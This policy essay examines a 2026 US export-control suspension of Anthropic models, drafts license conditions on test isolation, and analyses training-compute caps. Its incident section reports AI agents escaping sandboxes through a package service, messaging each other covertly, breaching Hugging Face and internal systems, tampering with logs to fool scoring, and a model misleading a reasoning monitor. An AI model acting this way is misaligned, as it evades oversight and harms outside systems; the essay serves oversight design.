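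The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said the company was given no details on the first call and was only asked to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that this call came at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, but an official described hours of talks earlier that day.

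The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that "you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person anywhere (Bloomberg, 2026). The requirement took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. According to Anthropic's side, the company had a little over four hours' warning by phone and none in writing.

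Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. But administration officials believed that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business. The published details support Anthropic's view of what Amazon demonstrated, but they don't establish what a more determined attacker could have done with the same method.

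### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and the two sides talked almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first.

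Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for removing the model so abruptly is weaker, though strong safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw.

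Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the letter withdrawing them, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- It would proactively detect and address security risks.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
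- It would report any malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published a more detailed list the same day, describing it as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

- The government would get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that it could test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share its new safeguards for testing. It would also share reports on threats before publishing them and take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
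- It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

### Whether the promises bind

These promises are not license conditions, and neither list sets a penalty for breaking them. For the commitments in the letter, however, Lutnick warned that Commerce could bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The closest equivalent at the NRC is a confirmatory action letter, which the agency can likewise follow with an order.

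But the NRC's letters can be much more specific. The San Onofre letter, for example, was specific about when the reactors could restart. Suppose Anthropic learned of a serious jailbreak and told the government a week later. Anthropic has publicly promised to investigate and notify "quickly", so officials and the company could argue for months about whether a week was too long. Commerce wouldn't need to win that argument, because it could also say that circumstances had changed.

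CAISI tested the new classifier before the controls ended, and early access would let government evaluators test later models. Neither list includes a reporting schedule, an outside auditor or a test that would show Anthropic had met its other commitments. Two lawyers at Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, write in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the specific terms remain undisclosed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic is meeting its commitments.

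### Comparison with an NRC order and an FCA notice

| | Commerce's June 12 letter | NRC order | FCA supervisory notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | A risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without specific supporting facts | The facts, and why they justify the remedy | The reasons for the restriction |
| Proportion | No stated weighing of harm to users | A cost test for new reactor requirements, with exceptions for compliance and adequate protection | The restriction must be proportionate to its aim |
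| Right to answer | An appeal within Commerce, with a hearing only if an official allows one | A written answer and a right to a hearing | Representations to the FCA, and the Upper Tribunal |
| Criteria for lifting | None | The listed terms, which an official can relax for good cause | No fixed criteria, but the firm can apply for a change |
| Publication | Not by Commerce | Normally public | Normally public once in effect |

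The stated grounds and the scope of the letter fit together badly. Lutnick used two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a license because an export might reach military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's requirement covered every foreign person, so it stopped a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian spy, and in practice it stopped Americans too. The department also didn't publish the letter. Bloomberg did so on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

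The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* gives a company 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. This looks like weak protection in Anthropic's case, because the Under Secretary works for Lutnick, who signed the letter. Court review is also limited, because the U.S. Code's *Title 50* exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a US agency in court.

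On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for much of the information that an NRC order would have contained. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they ask what facts the restriction was based on, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. Five weeks later, one of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require emergency orders issued under it to include much of the same information.

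### Is using a model an export?

The order's legality depends largely on whether a company exports a model when a foreigner types a question into it. The user gets an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. As Mayer Brown points out, the Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

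Commerce has two plausible replies. First, foreign users could ask a model enough questions to train an imitation of it, so access might give away some of the technology. Second, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) suggests that an answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. The Harvard Law Review essay responds to the first argument by comparing models to compiled software. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the US as an export.

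No court resolved this. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Was the order justified?

The administration's defense is that it had a credible warning about a model with unusual hacking abilities, had the NSA review it, and asked the company to act before using any legal power. IAPP reports that a senior official called the controls "a last resort". Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and needed no review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Waiting for a public rule might have left a real weakness open to criminals for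 months. Officials also loosened the restriction within two weeks and ended it in less than three, with a better filter in place.

Many critics accept that the government needs some power of this kind. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main objection is that a president could use the same secret process to hurt an enemy or help a friend. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The secrecy makes it hard for the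 administration to prove that this dispute did not influence the decision.

The critics have the stronger argument about procedure. An urgent threat can justify acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why the department failed to publish its reasons or criteria once the models were offline. The FCA published its reasons for restricting Binance's UK firm, and the restriction still took effect immediately. The public evidence leans toward Anthropic's view that the threat wasn't urgent, though much of that evidence comes from the company itself.

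The order also affected companies that never received a letter. Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before release, and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal".

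## Requiring added safeguards

Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the market partly by training a better filter. Under a licensing law, a regulator could require a fix like that as a license condition. The regulator could choose from six main kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Example of a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of test environments | What a model can reach during a test | Tests of hacking ability run on machines with no route to the internet |
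| Security of model weights | Theft or leaks of the model itself | The developer halves the number of accounts that can read the weights |
| Monitoring of internal use | How long misbehavior inside the company goes unnoticed | Software checks every action that AI agents take on company systems |
| Limits on access | Who can use a model, and with which protections switched off | Only named staff can run a model without its usual filters |
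| Incident reporting | How soon the regulator learns of a failure | The developer reports any unapproved internet access by a model within 72 hours |
| A revised safety case | The decision to release the next model | The developer releases nothing new until the regulator accepts the safety case |

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. It is the broadest of the six because the developer has to show that its protections work together, but it does little about models already in use.

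The regulator has to match the safeguard to the fault. A better filter doesn't help if a model is stolen, because the thieves can run the model without it. Incident reporting doesn't prevent incidents by itself, but the regulator can use the reports to decide which other safeguards a developer needs.

### Results and measures

A license condition can require a result, such as "no model under test may reach an outside system", and leave the method to the developer. Or it can prescribe a measure, such as disconnecting the test machines from the internet. Requiring a result gives the developer a reason to do whatever works, but the regulator may discover a breach only after the harm has occurred. The regulator can check a prescribed measure in advance, but the developer might carry it out perfectly and still have an accident.

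Regulators have long faced a similar choice between principles and rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a 70 mph speed limit with a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed". The speed limit is easier to enforce, and drivers know exactly what it allows. But a legislator has to know the right number, and a rule about a new technology can quickly go out of date. Companies can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests.

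Schuett and colleagues decide how specific a requirement should be by considering how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether the companies' interests match the public's. They concluded in 2024 that frontier AI law should start mostly with general principles, under close supervision, and add more rules as knowledge improved. They reasoned that developers knew much more than regulators, who would find it easier to judge a company's safety plan than to write one. In their view, reporting duties could already be quite specific, security requirements should be somewhere in the middle, and requirements for testing models and preventing misuse should stay general.

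That advice concerns rules for a whole industry. A corrective condition applies to one company after something has gone wrong, and the same four considerations then usually favor requiring a specific measure. Investigators may know exactly how the failure happened and which step would have prevented it. The company faces a harsher penalty next time, so it needs to know what would count as a breach. It also used poor judgment when it was free to interpret a general duty.

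A general condition may also add nothing to the existing law. If a court orders a reckless driver to drive at a reasonable speed, it only repeats what the law already requires. The court could instead order the driver to fit a device that keeps the car below 60 mph.

The usual drawbacks of specific rules are smaller here, because a condition has to suit only one company and the regulator can amend it without rewriting the rules for everyone else. The company may still do only what the condition requires, so the general duty should stay in force. If nobody yet knows why a safeguard failed, the first condition should require an investigation, because any fix the regulator specified would be a guess.

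### What failed in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

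OpenAI's technical report describes several missed chances to stop what followed. In May, during earlier training runs, AI agents began using the package service to leave each other messages and then to get online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The package service broke down on July 4. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the next day agents got out by a different route.

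Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. On July 20, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and used it on most of its internal coding work but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

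Anthropic's failure was simpler. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were working in test environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

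In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It dated from January, so a test environment had been open to the internet about six months before the company found the problem. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

### Drafting a condition

Suppose a developer's agents escape in a similar way, and the regulator decides to add a condition on isolation. A first draft might read:

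> The licensee must maintain adequate isolation of its test environments.

Both companies could have argued that they were complying with this. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and Anthropic believed the test machines were offline. After the next escape, the regulator would have to argue about what "adequate" meant. A better draft would be longer:

> This condition covers every test of hacking ability on a model with reduced safeguards, including tests that contractors run and tests of models the licensee does not plan to release. Test machines must have no route to the internet, direct or through a shared service. Two separately managed controls must each block outside traffic, and a live monitor must stop any run in which the model tries to escape. Before each test, the licensee must try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and record the result. It must keep these records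 and all network logs where the model cannot alter them, and send the records to the regulator every month. The licensee must have these measures in place by March 1, 2027, and must not run any covered test until it does. After an escape, it must stop all covered tests until it has searched for other ways out and reported the results to the regulator. The licensee's chief security officer, Maria Lopez, is responsible for compliance. The officer or a named deputy must be on call during every test. If there is a serious alert, they must stop the test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

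The first paragraph sets the condition's scope. Without that paragraph, the developer could argue that a contractor's machines weren't its own test environments, or that the condition didn't cover research models. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in a partner's test environments, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release.

The measures in the second paragraph cover indirect routes as well as direct ones. A ban on direct connections alone would have allowed OpenAI's package service, which the agents used to get out. Under this draft, the developer could copy the packages onto the test machines beforehand. With two separate controls, one mistake like Anthropic's would no longer be enough to put a model online. The monitor would give the developer a chance to stop an escape that got past both controls.

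The third paragraph requires evidence so that the developer can't assume the machines are offline. Trying to open an outside web page would probably have revealed Anthropic's fault in January. The logs need protection because a model might interfere with them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board at OpenAI, and that their efforts to fool the test's scoring system included trying to tamper with logs.

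The deadline keeps the developer from putting off the work, and the ban on testing before then keeps it from running further risky tests. The rule on restarting responds to what happened in early July, when OpenAI fixed the known holes and resumed testing before finding the next one.

Naming an officer makes clear who must act on a warning. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's new procedures, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious alert in that time.

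Some tests may need internet access, and Anthropic's guidance to outside testers allows for such cases. But this access is risky. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, the model took unauthorized actions online. The regulator could approve exceptions in advance, each with its own limits. It should also accept another safeguard if the developer shows that it works at least as well. Testing reveals dangerous abilities before a model's release, so a condition that discouraged it could make the public less safe.

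Both companies have since adopted many of these measures voluntarily. The main advantage of a license condition is that a company couldn't drop the measures when a launch was running late. Breaking a voluntary policy, like breaking Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June, may carry no set penalty. The regulator could also have the developer draft the measures and then make them binding, as the NRC does in a confirmatory order. This would use the developer's greater expertise.

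### Installed safeguards and working safeguards

An inspector could check much of the longer draft in a day or two by looking at the network settings, reading the logs and asking who was on call. Finding out whether a capable model could still escape is much harder. A simple connection test can reveal an open line to the internet, as in Anthropic's case, but not a software flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI's agents got out by combining several such flaws.

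Monitors are also difficult to judge. Anthropic tested its new monitors on incidents it had already found. The live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but another set, designed to review models' reasoning after a run, would have missed the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The live monitors' results show only that they can catch behavior Anthropic already knew to look for.

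Serious failures can also be too rare to find by sampling. The three incidents that Anthropic first reported involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. An inspector who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Outside specialists who try to break out would learn more than an inspector reading a sample, but their failure wouldn't prove that a more capable model would fail too.

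Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent escapes. For the most capable models, a regulator may therefore need to restrict what the developer builds or tests, as well as the environment it uses.

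## Capping training compute

A regulator can restrict what a developer builds by capping its training compute, so that the developer has to stop training when it reaches the limit. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in current laws aren't caps, because a developer that crosses one takes on extra duties but can keep training.

The developer in the earlier example secretly trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the regulator suspended work on that model and now lets the developer train new ones, on condition that it uses no more than 10^26 FLOP to train each. The condition needs a precise rule about which operations count, because a developer that once recorded a single run as several smaller projects will probably look for gaps in the rule.

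### Estimating the total

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes during training. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each token, which in many large models are only some of the total. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the weight.

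A model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is 10 percent below a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever earned a good score. If this adds 20 percent to the compute used, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer has broken the license condition.

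The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU AI Act include this formula and another based on hardware. The hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization, the share of peak speed they achieved. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilization, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Every operation counts equally, even if the developer uses faster, less precise arithmetic.

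The guidelines accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is too loose for a cap, though it may be good enough for deciding who has to file a report. A developer that reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^26. A license condition could require the developer to plan using the top of its range, then replace the estimate with chip logs as the run proceeds.

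### Which operations count

The FRONTIER Act counts compute much as New York's law does. It adds up the compute for "the original training run" and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. This would include the extra 20 percent in the example.

Unless a cap counts compute across all stages of training, a developer could exceed it by building a model in stages. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that takes a model trained just below a threshold and gives it additional general training, also below the threshold. Two stages of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would total 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, although neither stage reached the limit.

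Exempting small changes from a cap would reopen the gap. Under the EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This threshold sensibly spares thousands of small businesses. But if a cap had the same exemption, a developer could add 30 percent more compute four times and more than double the total.

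Models that already exceed the cap need a separate rule, because under cumulative counting even a small security fix would breach it. The regulator could set a much lower limit on further training of existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes this approach and would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

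The Commission's guidelines cover synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, but the bill's definition doesn't mention it. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count synthetic data that anyone can download, however, so a capped developer could use a lot of compute to generate a dataset, publish it and train on it without counting that compute toward its cap. A license condition should count the compute used to generate any data the developer or its affiliates paid for, whether or not the data is public.

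The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its parent's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. The developer in the example still has its secret 3 × 10^26 FLOP model and could use it as a parent to make a strong new model well within the cap. The condition should therefore forbid the developer to train on the suspended model's outputs, much as an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would.

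Whether to count failed runs is harder to decide. The Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only by teaching researchers something, such as a trial that leads to a more efficient training method, but it counts the earlier training of any weights the developer reuses. This seems right for a cap on each model. If a run crashes and the developer starts again from scratch, the wasted compute doesn't make the new model more capable. If the developer restarts from a saved checkpoint, the work before the crash counts. The guidelines also exclude safety testing, and a cap should do the same so that developers don't test less to save compute.

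### Four forms of cap

A regulator could cap the training compute for each model, the developer's total over a year, the number of chips the developer connects, or the growth in compute from one model to the next.

| Form | Example | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Per model | No model above 10^26 FLOP | Train several specialized models and use them together |
| Per period | No more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training a year | Move training to an affiliate, or record it as customer service |
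| Cluster size | No more than 10,000 connected chips | Train for longer, or link several sites |
| Growth | Each model at most twice the size of the last | Inflate the starting point with a wasteful run |

A cap on the compute used to train each model prevents the single largest increase in ability, but a large developer could still train many models under the cap. With 100,000 H100s running at about 40 percent of peak speed, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. At that rate, it could train twelve models a year, each for a different kind of work, and send each customer request to the model that handles it best.

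An annual total would prevent this, and it should include failed runs and experiments, or the developer could call most of its work experimental. Separating training from ordinary use is difficult because, in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which on a chip looks very similar to answering customers. Counting all computing would avoid the problem but would also force the developer to turn customers away.

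A limit on cluster size mainly slows large training runs. On 10,000 chips, the run that took 29 days would take more than nine months, giving inspectors more chances to notice it. The limit becomes weaker as developers get better at training across distant data centers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that future chips could use encrypted connections to limit how many work together.

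A growth limit suits a developer whose safety work hasn't kept up with its models. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Over three years, that rate multiplies compute by 125, while doubling each year multiplies it by eight. The regulator would need to set the starting point itself, based on an existing model. It would also need to limit growth per year rather than per release, because a developer allowed to double its compute with every release might release more often.

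For the developer that hid its training, a compute cap on each model combined with an annual cap on total training compute would probably work best. The annual cap would stop the developer from making up for the per-model cap by training many models, and the regulator could check both caps with the same chip records.

Any of these caps has to cover affiliates and rented chips. Under the FRONTIER Act, affiliates' revenue and spending count toward whether a developer is large, but the compute rule refers only to changes "the developer applies", so a sister company could argue that its fine-tuning doesn't count. The condition should cover all training by the developer, its affiliates and anyone working for them, wherever the chips are. It should also require a list of every data center and cloud account they use.

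### How a fixed cap weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a developer under a fixed cap can build much more capable models over time. If efficiency triples every year, a developer capped at 10^26 FLOP will be able to train a model after two years that would have required 9 × 10^26 FLOP when the cap was set.

Until recently, a common estimate was that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. That is probably too low. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was a factor of about ten, including post-training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. Researchers usually estimate the rate by finding newer models that match an older model's test scores with less training compute, or by fitting a statistical model to data on many models. Both methods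 rely on sparse data because developers publish little about their training compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a main estimate of 6× algorithmic progress per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is near the top of the range, although the median in the same data is 16×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is at the low end. It uses experiments on small models, and Epoch AI converts its results to 2.23× per year for models trained with 10^23 FLOP.

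| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | What 10^26 FLOP buys after two years, in starting-year FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 5 × 10^26 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^28 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 3.6 × 10^29 |

A capped developer would probably gain less than these figures imply. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so part of the measured progress came from training bigger models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers an estimated 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, and the remaining 2.6-fold gain is only about 9 percent a year. If this pattern continued, a developer held at 10^26 FLOP would miss the gains that appear only in larger models.

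But the experiments behind this argument used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the results for large models are extrapolations. Epoch AI also attributes much of the recent progress to better training data, which a capped developer could still buy or make. And a license condition would restrict only one company. Its competitors would keep training larger models and publishing some of their methods, and the capped company could copy those methods or train on the larger models' outputs.

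The regulator could lower the cap on a schedule to keep the developer's models at about the same level of capability. If training efficiency rose tenfold each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP after a year. Such a schedule is risky because the rate of improvement is uncertain. If efficiency only doubled that year, the developer would lose 80 percent of its effective compute, and if it rose fiftyfold, the developer would have five times as much as before.

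It would be safer to set a cap for six months and then review it. At a tenfold annual rate, efficiency improves about threefold in six months, so even a fixed cap wouldn't become obsolete before the review. The regulator could then look at how capable the developer's newest models were for the compute used to train them, which would be better evidence than an industry average.

Current laws aren't designed for lowering limits. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its 10^26 threshold to account for efficiency gains and other changes, but not lower it. The European Union's *AI Act* tells the Commission to amend its threshold when technology makes this necessary, and there too the pressure is to raise it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 FLOP within months. Raising a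 threshold makes sense when it is used to choose which companies to supervise, since there is no point in supervising models that have become ordinary. But a cap meant to hold one company's models at a certain level of capability has to go down as efficiency improves.

### Compute spent when a model is used

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by giving it more computing power for each task, which a cap on training doesn't limit. The model might reason for longer before it answers, or make several attempts and choose the best.

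Epoch AI's survey of estimates puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. The gain comes partly from extra training that taught the models to use long reasoning well, and partly from using more compute when the models are run.

Developers can, to some extent, trade training compute for the compute used to run a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training can make a model about ten times cheaper to run for the same results. A capped developer could do the reverse, training a smaller model and using more compute each time it runs. This would be expensive when serving millions of customers but affordable for a few important internal jobs, such as searching for software flaws or designing the next model.

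Chips are also getting better at running AI agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A regulator worried about how a developer uses its models internally could also limit how many agents the developer runs at once or how much compute the agents use on a single task. Those limits would need separate monitoring because the same chips may be serving customers.

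### Checking the total

Inspectors can estimate the total with the hardware formula. An H100 at about 40 percent utilization performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is about 2.9 million chip-days, too much work to hide in a small facility.

The regulator could use this to check a developer's accounts. Suppose the developer controls 100,000 H100s for 90 days, giving it 9 million chip-days. According to data center records, 6.5 million went to serving customers and half a million to safety tests, which leaves 2 million for training. At 40 percent utilization, 2 million chip-days produce about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the cap. At 60 percent, they produce just over 10^26. The inspectors would therefore need evidence of the actual utilization, and would need to check that the chip-days recorded as serving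 customers weren't used for reinforcement learning.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that oversight of training compute in the EU, the US and the UK has so far relied on developers' own figures. The survey also rates hardware-level methods of governing compute, and some of the useful ones already exist.

| Method | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours a customer used | In use for billing |
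| Electricity meters | That a large site is working hard, but not on what | In use |
| Software that recognizes training | Whether a job looks like training | Works with cooperative customers |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Feasible soon |
| Metering inside the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs years of development |

Billing records are the best place to start because cloud companies have commercial reasons to keep them accurate. One provider's records don't show what the developer rents elsewhere or the chips it owns. The list of data centers and accounts in the license condition would help the regulator account for both. Cloud companies could also warn the regulator when the developer's chip-hours reached, say, half the cap, without looking at its code or data.

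Software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But Ansari found no systematic test against customers trying to disguise their work, and a developer that has already falsified records might well try to do so.

In-person inspections of AI training, like those nuclear inspectors routinely carry out at plants, are still a proposal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty under which a developer would report its code, data and expected FLOP before a large run. Inspectors would examine sensitive material at the developer's site, ask for the model at certain checkpoints, and pause the run if the results alarmed them. A national regulator could apply a similar procedure to one company without a treaty. It could also make the developer repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the run to confirm that the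 recorded work produces the recorded result.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) discusses a way to find hidden training runs. An auditor would send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that didn't reply in time might be busy with unreported work. The auditor wouldn't learn what the chip was computing.

Hardware-based licensing would go further by making the chip enforce the cap. In one design Ansari describes, small security circuits in the chip hold an allowance that falls with every authorized computation. The chip would stop when its allowance ran out, and the regulator would have to issue a new license to restart it. Ten thousand of these circuits would occupy less than 1 percent of an H100.

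*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case. This processor could prove that a model used fewer than a set number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure, or block large runs that had no valid license. H100s already have counters that track operations, but people can access them through the chip's built-in software, so a dishonest developer might alter the readings. According to an estimate in Ansari's survey, secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A regulator that imposed a cap today would have to rely on records and inspectors.

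Efficiency gains will also make checking harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at roughly 10,000 H100s, a site that draws about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites may look like ordinary buildings. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so it currently poses little threat to the cap. If efficiency improves tenfold, the same cluster could take under ten months to train a model equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP today.

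The regulator of a licensed company has advantages that a treaty inspector may lack. It knows whom to inspect, and it can demand contracts, interview employees and threaten the license. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A company can hide chips from satellites much more easily than from its chip seller, its power company and its own staff.

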